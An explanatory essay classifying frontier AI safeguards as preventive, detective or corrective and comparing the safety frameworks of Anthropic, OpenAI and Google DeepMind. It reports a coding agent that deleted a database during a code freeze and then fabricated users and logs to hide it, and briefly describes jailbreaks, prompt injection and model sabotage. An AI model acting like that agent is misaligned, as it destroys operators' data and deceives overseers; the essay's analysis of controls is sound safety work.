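# Preventive and detective controls in frameworks for managing frontier AI risk

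## What are preventive, detective and corrective controls, and how is an AI safeguard classified?

A control is a measure that an organisation uses to keep a risk within limits it can accept. Auditors and security engineers sort controls by their relation to a harmful event. A preventive control keeps the event from happening or makes it less likely. A detective control reveals the event, or signs of it, but does not itself stop it. A corrective control limits, reverses or repairs the damage once someone has found the event. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the controls in place.

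The same classification applies to safeguards on frontier AI, a common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several companies that develop such models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting the severe risks their models could pose, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Many of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. It matters a good deal whether those safeguards stop the harm or only alert someone to it. People who read the same list of safeguards disagree about which ones do which, and part of the disagreement is about words, since two engineers can agree on every technical fact about a filter and still classify it differently.

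### Three types of control in one payment

A company might require two signatures on every bank transfer to a supplier above a certain sum. This is a preventive control because the second signatory can block payment of a false invoice by declining to sign. At the end of the month, an accountant compares the company's ledger with the bank's statement. This reconciliation is a detective control because it reveals false payments that both signatories missed, but only after the money has gone. Asking the bank or the recipient to return the money is a corrective control, which may recover all, some or none of it.

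US federal agencies follow much the same sequence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets their rules in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, and the 2025 edition puts new emphasis on preventive controls. For payments, GAO lists checks of identity and eligibility and a supervisor's approval beforehand, reviews and data analysis afterwards, and recovery of overpayments. However, it recognises only two types of control, preventive and detective, which differ mainly in timing. Its detective control both discovers an unintended event and corrects it in good time, and its effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction is made. There is good reason to treat correction separately, because a reconciliation can find a false payment without anyone acting to recover the money.

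A second definition comes from *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. In *AS 2201*, preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud that could lead to a misstatement in the accounts, and detective controls aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. This definition involves two events, the error and the misstatement, and a control that comes too late to stop the first can still stop the second. For example, a reconciliation comes after the error, but if the accountant corrects the entry before the company publishes its accounts, the misstatement never appears.

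The PCAOB also distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A control is deficient in design if it would miss its objective even when it operates as planned. It is deficient in operation if it is well designed but does not operate as planned, or if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. For example, requiring a second signature is a preventive control, but it is deficient in operation if the second signatory signs everything without reading it. A control's type therefore does not determine its quality, and a preventive control that does not work can be worse than having no control if people trust it.

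### From auditing to information security

These terms developed in auditing. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of US accounting and auditing associations, published its internal control framework in 1992, and it became the usual reference for company accounts. COSO describes control activities as preventive or detective, and its examples include approvals, verifications and reconciliations. GAO keeps its standards consistent with COSO's, so the two read much alike.

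Information security adopted the scheme and made correction a separate category. ISO/IEC 27002:2022, an international catalogue of security controls, labels each control as preventive, detective or corrective, and a control can have more than one label. The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, includes functions called Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, as well as others for governance and identifying risks. Protect corresponds roughly to prevention and Detect to detection, while Respond and Recover divide correction into handling an incident under way and returning to normal operations afterwards. ISO/IEC and NIST have since written separate documents for AI.

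In all these schemes, a control's label omits the event that the control is supposed to prevent or detect. This weakness hardly matters for a door lock, because everyone assumes the event is a burglary. It matters more for a program that reads an AI model's output, because several different things can go wrong in sequence.

### Detect, decide, act

Process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, has a stricter definition of a safeguard. Its engineers often draw a risk as a bow-tie diagram. The "top event" in the middle is the moment people lose control of a hazard, such as when fuel overflows a storage tank. The threats that could lead to it are on the left, and its consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers sit between the threats and the top event, and mitigation barriers between the top event and its consequences.

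The standard guidance is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute. Its glossary requires a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. A prevention barrier must be able, on its own, to stop a threat from leading to the top event. An active barrier, one that has to do something to work, must itself detect the problem, decide on a response and act.

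A sensor or a valve alone is therefore not a barrier. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in a paper on how to use the book *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, report that engineers often list a single piece of equipment, such as an emergency shutdown valve, as a barrier. The valve closes only when it receives a signal, so the complete barrier consists of a pressure sensor, a logic controller and the valve. A passive barrier does not need all these parts. The wall around a fuel tank, for example, holds back a spill whether or not anyone has noticed it.

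A person can supply some or all of the three elements. *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fuel tank that is about to overflow, where one barrier is a level alarm together with an operator who responds to it. The tank overflows if the alarm has failed without anyone knowing, or if the operator sees the alarm and responds wrongly. Training, competence and a good safety culture make the right response more likely, but they cannot stop the flow of fuel, so Manton and colleagues classify them as supports for the barrier, not as barriers.

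Applying the criteria for a barrier guards against the common error of counting too many. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed prevention barriers and 32 supposed mitigation barriers. Once engineers apply the criteria, they usually find that a threat has between one and five barriers. Johnson and colleagues warn that a long list leads managers to believe an accident cannot happen because so many barriers exist.

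Lists of AI safeguards can lead readers to mistake activities that support a safeguard for safeguards themselves. For example, red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard, finds weaknesses that developers can repair. A developer who skips it is probably relying on a flawed safeguard, but the exercise does not itself stop a later attack. It supports the safeguard as maintenance supports a valve. Staff training, internal audits and oversight committees also play this supporting role.

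### The classification rule

The rule used throughout combines the auditors' three types with the engineers' insistence on a complete barrier:

1. Name the harmful event.
2. Ask whether the control can stop that event without anyone acting later. If it can, it is preventive for that event.
3. If it cannot, but it reveals the event or signs of it, it is detective.
4. If it works on the damage after someone has found the event, it is corrective.

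"Later" means after the control has finished its own work. The second signatory on a payment has to act, but the signature is part of the control and comes before the money moves. The tank alarm by itself is detective, because an operator still has to respond. The alarm, operator and valve together are preventive if the operator has a defined duty to respond and enough time to do it. Anyone who calls an alarm preventive should therefore be able to say who responds to it and how fast.

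A control can count as preventive even if it does not always stop the event. Under the bow-tie guidance, a barrier must be able to end the sequence completely. The definition of a preventive control is deliberately looser and includes controls that only make the event less likely, because hardly any safeguard on an AI model would meet the stricter standard, and an empty category would be of little use. Evidence is needed to establish how much less likely a given control makes the event.

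Whether a control is preventive or detective depends on the event in question. Suppose an attacker steals an employee's password and uses it to enter the network where a company keeps the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Security software detects that the login comes from an unusual place. The software is a detective control for the intrusion, because the attacker is already inside. If it locks the account before the attacker copies the weights, it is also a preventive control for the theft. If it only sends a message to an analyst, who reads it after the weights have been copied, it is detective for both events.

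A company can call almost any control preventive by naming an event far enough down the chain. For example, monitoring that is useless against a break-in may still come before some final catastrophe. A critic can also make almost any control seem detective by choosing an early enough event. The remedy is to choose the event before looking at the control, and to choose the harm that the safety claim is about. For frontier AI, the usual candidates are fairly few: a user obtains serious help with a weapon, an outsider steals the weights, a model that can act on its own takes a destructive action, or a company releases a model with a dangerous ability and without the safeguards that the ability calls for.

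*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 52 documented failures of AI agents and language models. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. If the event is the deletion, a rule that a person must approve such a command before it runs would be a preventive control. A log of the agent's commands would be detective, and restoring the data from a backup would be corrective.

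The false logs complicate this, because a record that the agent can alter may reveal nothing. Ng and colleagues propose a log in which each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. In symbols, h<sub>i</sub> = H(e<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>), where e<sub>i</sub> is the i-th event and H is a fixed hash function. Changing an old entry breaks every fingerprint after it, and a check will show the break. This log is a much better detective control, but it is still detective, because even a perfect record of the deletion does not restore the database.

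### Hard cases

Some AI safeguards take a little reasoning to classify, and refusal training is the easiest of these. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. If the unwanted event is a user getting this help from the model, refusal training is preventive, because a refusal stops the event and nobody has to act afterwards.

A model's trained refusal is still an unusual preventive control. It has no separate sensor, controller and valve that an engineer could test individually, because the model learns both to recognize the request and to refuse it through the same training. It also fails in ways that are hard to foresee. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have refused. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules, as the "DAN" prompt for ChatGPT did, and others add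 a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. Ng and colleagues contrast refusal training and similar methods with fixed rules, such as a requirement that a person approve each command. They argue that training produces statistical tendencies and fails silently, whereas the violation of a fixed rule is visible. They conclude that the safety of agents should rest on mechanisms outside the model. Their argument concerns how strong the control is and how soon anyone would notice its failure, not its type, so a refusal that works half the time still counts as a preventive control, though a weak one.

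Blocking classifiers cause more disagreement. A blocking classifier is a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs as they occur and stops those it classes as harmful. It is a preventive control for the event that harmful text reaches the user, because it has all three elements of an active barrier and nobody has to act later. The classifier scores the text, and the system compares the score with a cut-off and withholds the text if the score is too high. Some people class it as detective because most of its work is detection. If the system instead delivers the text and queues a copy for review, the same classifier becomes a detective control. Whether a classifier is preventive or detective therefore depends on how the company has set it up.

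For outputs, the timing of the block also matters. Many services show an answer word by word as the model writes it. If the classifier halts an answer halfway, it has prevented the user from seeing the second half but only detected the first. Whether that is good enough depends on what the first half contained.

A preventive control of this kind can be no better than the detector inside it. The detector's recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If users make N harmful attempts and the recall is r, the classifier blocks at most rN of them. As an illustration, with 1,000 attempts and a recall of 95 percent, at least 50 succeed unless something else stops them. Similarly, a false-positive rate of only 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 refusals among ten million harmless requests. A developer can reduce these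 refusals by raising the classifier's cut-off, but this also tends to lower the recall. Detection and prevention are therefore not really competing investments when the preventive control relies on a detector.

After-the-fact monitoring is the review of a model's use or behaviour after an output or action has occurred. It is always detective for that output or action, however sophisticated or fast the analysis is. Whether it prevents a later event is harder to decide. For example, an investigator may notice that a user has spent three weeks asking about growing a pathogen, and may intervene before the user has a working method. The event to prevent is the user obtaining the complete method, which no single answer provides. Monitoring alone does not prevent this, but monitoring, investigation and intervention together may do so if they finish in time. A company that wants to classify the combination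 as preventive should show that they usually do.

Monitoring may also deter misuse. GAO observes that controls which raise the chance of detection and prosecution can discourage people from attempting fraud. The same applies to users who know that a company reviews their conversations and could identify them. Under the rule, monitoring is still detective, because deterrence works by influencing a person's decision to act, and monitoring doesn't block anyone who acts anyway. Deterrence is better treated as a possible side effect that needs its own evidence. It presumably works worst on people who hide their identity well, who are among those a company would most like to stop.

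An account ban can be corrective or preventive, depending on which misuse is being considered. It is corrective for the misuse that led to it, though often a weak correction, because the company cannot take back what the model has already told the user. It is preventive for further misuse from the same account. It is preventive for further misuse by the same person only as far as the company can keep that person from opening a new account, and it does not stop them from using a rival's model. A statement that a company "bans malicious users" could refer to any of these effects, but most readers will probably take it to mean that the ban prevents further misuse by the same person.

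The distinction matters most for capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit software flaws without help. An evaluation alone is detective, because it leaves the abilities of the model and its users unchanged. It can become part of a preventive control when combined with a deployment gate, a rule that forbids the company to release a model, or use it internally, until stated conditions hold. The company uses the evaluation to detect the danger, compares the result with a capability threshold to decide what to do, and acts by withholding the model. Together, these steps are meant to prevent the company from releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards it calls for.

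Like the tank alarm, this barrier can fail at any of its three elements. The test may miss an ability the model has, the threshold may be too vague for any result to clearly cross it, or the managers who should withhold the model may release it anyway. Auditors call the last failure management override, and the PCAOB lists it among the inherent limits of internal control. A barrier that applies only to public release also comes too late to prevent anything the model does during months of use inside the company.

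### Two schemes for AI agents

Two groups of researchers have recently published schemes of this kind for AI agents, systems in which a model pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to run code, change files or send messages. Both schemes start from the familiar vocabulary, but their types and contents differ.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and extracted 452 safeguards. It classifies safeguards into five types. Preventive controls seek to keep an attack from entering the system or the agent from choosing an unsafe tool, for instance through a list of permitted tools. Detective controls identify suspicious content or behaviour. Containment controls limit the effects of a successful attack. Corrective controls remove or repair whatever the attacker has corrupted, and recovery controls support the response after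 an incident.

Ng and colleagues sort controls into four types, mainly by when they act. Preventive mechanisms screen inputs and gate actions before execution, detective mechanisms operate during or after execution, and corrective mechanisms follow detection. The fourth type, structural, covers limits built into the system's architecture, such as a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's code can run without reaching anything outside. Such limits on what a model or its code can reach are also called isolation.

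The table compares how the two groups classify some common safeguards, and includes the classification that results from applying the rule. Prompt injection, in the first row, is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document so that an agent will read and obey them.

| Safeguard | Truong-Le and colleagues | Ng and colleagues | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection detector on inputs | Detective | Preventive | Preventive for the agent's obeying the instruction if it blocks the input; detective if it only flags it |
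| Classifier on outputs | Not among the examples | Detective | Preventive for harmful text reaching the user if it withholds the text; detective if it only flags it |
| Human approval before an action | Containment | Preventive, as a permission gate | Preventive for the action |
| Sandbox | Containment | Structural | Preventive for damage outside the sandbox |
| Log of the agent's actions | Recovery in one list, detective in another | Detective | Detective |
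| Rollback to an earlier state | Corrective | Corrective | Corrective |

Only the last row shows full agreement, but little of the disagreement in the other rows is about how the safeguards work. Truong-Le and colleagues take the event to be an attack that gets into the agent's working material. Human approval and a sandbox come too late to prevent that, and Truong-Le and colleagues say explicitly that neither keeps malicious content out. If the event were the deletion of a database, both would come in time. For the prompt-injection detector, the difference is about where the control ends. Truong-Le and colleagues classify the detector by its function, identifying suspicious content, while Ng and colleagues classify it by its position before execution, apparently assuming that something will stop the input once the detector has flagged it.

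Ng and colleagues classify input classifiers as preventive and output classifiers as detective, although the two may be nearly the same program. This is consistent if the event is the model producing a harmful text, since an output classifier can only examine text that already exists. It is strange if the event is a user receiving the text, which is usually what people worry about. Their abstract also lists output filters among the mechanisms that block dangerous actions before they happen. The two statements can be reconciled because the paper uses "preventive" both for one of the four types of mechanism and for the whole group that contains all four. Depending on which passage they quoted, a reader could accurately report that the paper treats output screening as prevention or as detection.

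Classifying a safeguard by type leaves room for judgement, as Truong-Le and colleagues found when two of them classified the safeguards independently. They chose the same type for 69 percent of the 165 safeguards that could be compared. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders' kappa was 0.41, which implies that they would have agreed in about 48 percent of cases by chance alone. When they sorted attacks into eight classes, their kappa was 0.75. They found it much harder to agree on the type of a safeguard than on the class of an attack, even though they worked on the same project and had written definitions. They resolved the differences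 afterwards by going back to the sources.

This uncertainty also affects the totals for each type. In their final count, Truong-Le and colleagues classify 54.6 percent of 452 safeguards as preventive, 31.2 percent as detective, 10.6 percent as containment, 3.1 percent as corrective and 0.4 percent as recovery. If the event is defined as harm outside the agent's own environment, most of the containment controls become preventive. Reclassifying all 48 would raise the preventive share to about 65 percent. Counting detectors that block what they flag as preventive would raise it further, but the published totals do not show how many of the 141 detective controls do so. The figures also describe safeguards that researchers have proposed and studied, which may differ considerably from those that companies have installed.

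## Which kinds of control do AI companies' safety frameworks promise?

Outsiders can learn from a company's safety framework which safeguards the company intends to use and how firmly it commits to them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote three of the best known. Nearly all the controls these three companies promise are preventive or detective, and very few are corrective. Much of the prevention consists of plans, examples and conditions that leave the company free to do something else.

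### Five families of safeguards

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sorted safeguards into five families: capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for outside defenders. It grouped them by how they work, so one family can contain more than one type of control.

Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. A developer can filter texts about pathogens out of the training data, or try to erase the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to decline to share it. Both are preventive if the event is a user obtaining serious help with a weapon. However, capability limitation works even if nothing recognises the request as harmful, while a model trained to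 refuse has to recognise a harmful request every time.

Access control determines who can use a model or its riskier abilities. Companies use identity checks, limits on requests, and programmes for trusted customers. These measures prevent misuse by the people they keep out, but not by someone who passes the checks. A record of that person's identity may still help investigators later.

"Detection and intervention" includes both preventive controls, such as classifiers that withhold a harmful answer, and detective controls, such as teams that review flagged conversations the next day. A company that reports using "detection and intervention" therefore has not made clear whether it prevents harm.

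Support for outside defenders means helping people beyond the company, such as software maintainers and public health agencies. The type of control depends on what the defenders do with the help. Repairing a software flaw before anyone attacks it is preventive, noticing an outbreak early is detective, and stockpiling vaccine mostly limits the damage. The company does not control whether any of this happens, so its own contribution is better described as support for somebody else's control.

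Company frameworks also contain deployment gates and security controls against theft of the model weights, neither of which fits these families well. Both are mainly preventive, and they include some of the firmest commitments in the frameworks.

### Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

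The central table of Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers present a strong argument that their model does not make catastrophic harm by individuals and small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it does commit to keeping or improving what it calls its ASL-3 protections.

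AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combines several controls. Classifiers screen requests and answers to prevent users from obtaining harmful help, and Anthropic promises to keep them at least as robust as its first version, called Constitutional Classifiers. Access controls let trusted users be exempted from the classifiers. They are unusual among access controls because they loosen another safeguard, but they are still preventive, since they keep untrusted people from getting the exemption. Threat intelligence, which means finding out what attackers are doing, is a detective control. Red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, support the classifiers.

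Anthropic firmly commits to the existence and strength of these protections, but this commitment does not extend to the harm they are meant to prevent. It expects to keep meeting its own recommendation but does not guarantee that it will, because attackers keep adapting. Any honest developer would probably say the same about its classifiers.

A non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, shows how the company intended the parts to work together:

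- Staff would vet partners who needed looser safeguards.
- Classifiers would score requests and answers in real time, and update the score as the model wrote each fragment of text.
- Slower classifiers would examine the text in more depth without delaying the user. A cheap model might pick out suspicious material for a stronger one to analyse.
- A rapid-response team would look for new jailbreaks and patch them, mainly by retraining the classifiers.

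The vetting and the real-time classifiers are preventive, and the slower classifiers are detective. The patch is harder to classify because it is preventive for the next person who tries the same jailbreak but does nothing about the help that earlier users already received.

The same plan lists security controls of both types. Requiring several people to authorise access to the model weights is a preventive control against theft. Fake model weights, which Anthropic planned to leave as bait for intruders, are a detective control. Since May 2025, the policy has not required the ASL-3 standard to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has compromised. Anthropic reasons that the danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft.

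Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state for its most advanced threshold, automated research. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from the published principles for its models. The logs would be a detective control against sabotage. They would be part of a preventive control only if Anthropic responded before the sabotage took effect, and the policy does not commit the company to respond within a given time.

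The logging plan is best read as a goal rather than a firm commitment. It appears under the words "We will", as the ASL-3 protections do, but the column summarises commitments from several documents, including Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public goals against which it will grade itself, and as "not hard commitments". The plans for research projects on unusually strong security, and for internal red-teaming that finds more jailbreaks than the bug bounty's participants do, are probably goals of this kind too.

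The largest change in version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concerns the deployment gate. Version 2.2 (2025) begins with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had promised from the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

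In version 3.4, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

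Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers pause and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is plausible for harms that a rival's model could cause just as easily, but weaker for harms that begin inside the company, such as the theft of its own weights or sabotage by its own model. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. A commitment to pause only on strong evidence about other companies' models and safeguards will probably not apply most of the time. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its managers.

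Anthropic's framework now relies heavily on disclosure. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards and the risk remaining after them. It commits either to keep its practices in line with each report or to track and report noteworthy changes. A safeguard could therefore lapse without breaking the commitment, as long as Anthropic reported it. However, the company says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

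### OpenAI sets conditions for release and for development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI, and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical threshold could open a new route to such harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

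OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified them. On paper, this halt is the strongest preventive commitment in the three frameworks, because it applies before release and does not depend on what competitors do.

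At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This goes a little too far, because OpenAI's procedure requires a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and a level for it to reach. But the framework does not contain the levels, so an outsider cannot tell in advance what result would keep a model from being released.

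OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users by the claim each would support. "Robustness" is the claim that users cannot get dangerous help from the model. Its safeguards include refusal training and unlearning. "Trust-based access" is the claim that the people with access will not misuse it. Both claims rely on preventive controls. "Usage monitoring" is the claim that, if the model helps, monitors can stop or catch users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

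The event in that last claim comes after the user's first harmful answer, so monitoring can support the claim even if several users get some dangerous help, as long as OpenAI intervenes before the harm becomes too great. OpenAI also lists the automatic blocking of requests and answers under usage monitoring, along with human investigations, account bans and reports to the police. Blocking is a preventive control against harmful answers reaching the user, while the investigations are detective controls. The group therefore includes both kinds of control, although its heading suggests detection.

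OpenAI has a second list for models that might cause severe harm on their own. Limits on internet access, credentials and files isolate the model and are preventive controls against damage outside the permitted area. Human approval of an agent's actions is also preventive. A log that the agent cannot edit, reviewed later, is detective. One entry, the claim that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, is a capability evaluation result rather than a safeguard. It can be a good reason to think a model is safe, but it no longer holds once a later model shows that ability when tested.

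OpenAI describes both lists as illustrative and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. It is firmer about security controls, and for High models it requires several, including multi-factor authentication, access limited to what each job needs, approval of critical changes by several people, and staff on call at all hours to respond to incidents. Most of these are preventive controls against theft of the model weights.

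In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. The largest planned training run was still on hold at that point, while smaller runs and tests continued.

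In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company had restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, lists safeguards that include stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

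It is debatable whether these events satisfied the halt rule. OpenAI slowed down at considerable cost, which is evidence that the threshold affected its behaviour, but it did not halt all development of Astra between 7 August and 1 September. It could reply that the rule applies to models that have reached the Critical threshold, and that it had strengthened the safeguards by the time it found that Astra had done so. On that reading, OpenAI could keep training a model for weeks while deciding whether it was dangerous enough to stop. The 2025 framework also lists no safeguards for the Critical level and gives only illustrations for High. OpenAI described the new safeguards in its announcements and decided itself that they were enough.

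In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, it said it would develop the framework further to bring together the new safeguards across training and deployment. Its September announcements still use the 2025 thresholds and mention no new version. The Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new laws and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

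### Google DeepMind reviews the remaining risk before release

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) assesses the model of that name against both sets of levels.

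Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the critical levels. An alert is a detective control because it shows that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. The company must then analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. A preventive control applies later, when the company may release a model that has reached one of its levels only if an internal governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, the body must also have a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

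For misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires the review of deployment safeguards only for external release, not for internal use or further development. It regards background checks and access restrictions as sufficient against misuse by employees. For risks from automated research and misaligned models, the review also covers "high-risk" internal use, such as having a model build the company's security infrastructure, but not further development. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt, although it makes protection of the weights a condition for continuing to develop a model.

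Google DeepMind says that deployment safeguards "may include" safety training, monitoring, moderation of accounts, patching of jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties, but it does not commit to particular ones. The list mixes preventive, detective and supporting measures, and a deployment could satisfy the framework with any combination that the governance body accepted. The argument for this approach is that safeguards change quickly, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. However, outsiders have to trust the governance body, and Google DeepMind says very little about it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new thresholds but argues that the governance section is thin and that accountability to anyone outside the company is limited.

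Google DeepMind recommends security levels for model weights based on a scale by RAND, a research institute. It recommends "2+" for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and 4 for one that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers. The examples for 2+ include preventive controls, such as sandboxes for untrusted inputs, and detective ones, such as searching the network for intruders. However, the company may apply a lower level than it recommends if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

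### The commitments compared

The table classifies the main commitments. "Firm" means the company says it will do something and does not present it as a goal or an example. People outside the company may still be unable to enforce a firm commitment.

| Safeguard | Company | Harmful event | Type | Firm commitment or goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifiers under ASL-3 | Anthropic | User obtains serious help with a chemical or biological weapon | Preventive | Firm, though the details may change |
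| Threat intelligence on jailbreaks | Anthropic | Same | Detective | Firm, as part of ASL-3 |
| Logs of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | Anthropic | Employee or model sabotages development | Detective | Goal |
| Delay of development and deployment | Anthropic | Company develops or releases a highly capable model without a strong safety argument | Preventive | Firm only in two situations that depend on competitors |
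| Sufficient safeguards before release at High | OpenAI | Company releases a dangerous model without them | Preventive | Firm, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| Halt to development at Critical | OpenAI | Company develops such a model without adequate safeguards | Preventive | Firm until OpenAI specifies the safeguards |
| Refusal training and automatic blocking | OpenAI | User obtains serious help with a weapon or cyberattack | Preventive | Example |
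| Human investigation of suspicious use | OpenAI | Misuse reaches an unacceptable scale | Detective; preventive if a ban follows in time | Example |
| Restricted access to weights | OpenAI | Outsider steals the weights | Preventive | Firm at High |
| Security monitoring and incident response | OpenAI | Intruder enters the network | Detective and corrective | Firm at High |
| Review of remaining risk before release | Google DeepMind | Company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Preventive | Firm, but an internal body judges |
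| Safety training, monitoring and user verification | Google DeepMind | User obtains serious help with a weapon or cyberattack | Mixed | Example |
| Security levels for weights | Google DeepMind | Outsider steals the weights | Mostly preventive | Recommendation, with alternatives |
| Monitoring after release | Google DeepMind | Misuse or misaligned behaviour by a released model | Detective | Firm in outline; changes "may" follow |

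Most of the firm commitments to prevention are deployment gates and security controls. Except for Anthropic's classifiers, the frameworks mainly list as examples the safeguards that operate while people use the model, probably because the techniques change quickly. A company could therefore replace a preventive safeguard with a detective one and still comply with its framework, as long as its own reviewers found the result sufficient.

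All three companies also make some commitments depend on their competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind may treat the weak safeguards of another public model as a reason to accept more risk from its own. This makes some sense, because blocking a request achieves little if the same user can get the same answer elsewhere, but if every company measures itself against the others, one careless release can loosen the safeguards on several models. OpenAI's conditions guard against this better than Google DeepMind's because they require OpenAI's safeguards to remain stronger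 than the careless company's.

### Few promises of correction

None of the three frameworks commits its company to withdrawing a released model if the model's safeguards fail. OpenAI comes closest. Its board can reverse decisions, presumably including a decision to release, and the company will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Google DeepMind says it may update its safeguards and safety cases based on information from monitoring after release. Anthropic makes only a weak promise, that it would strongly consider pausing deployment to make its models safer.

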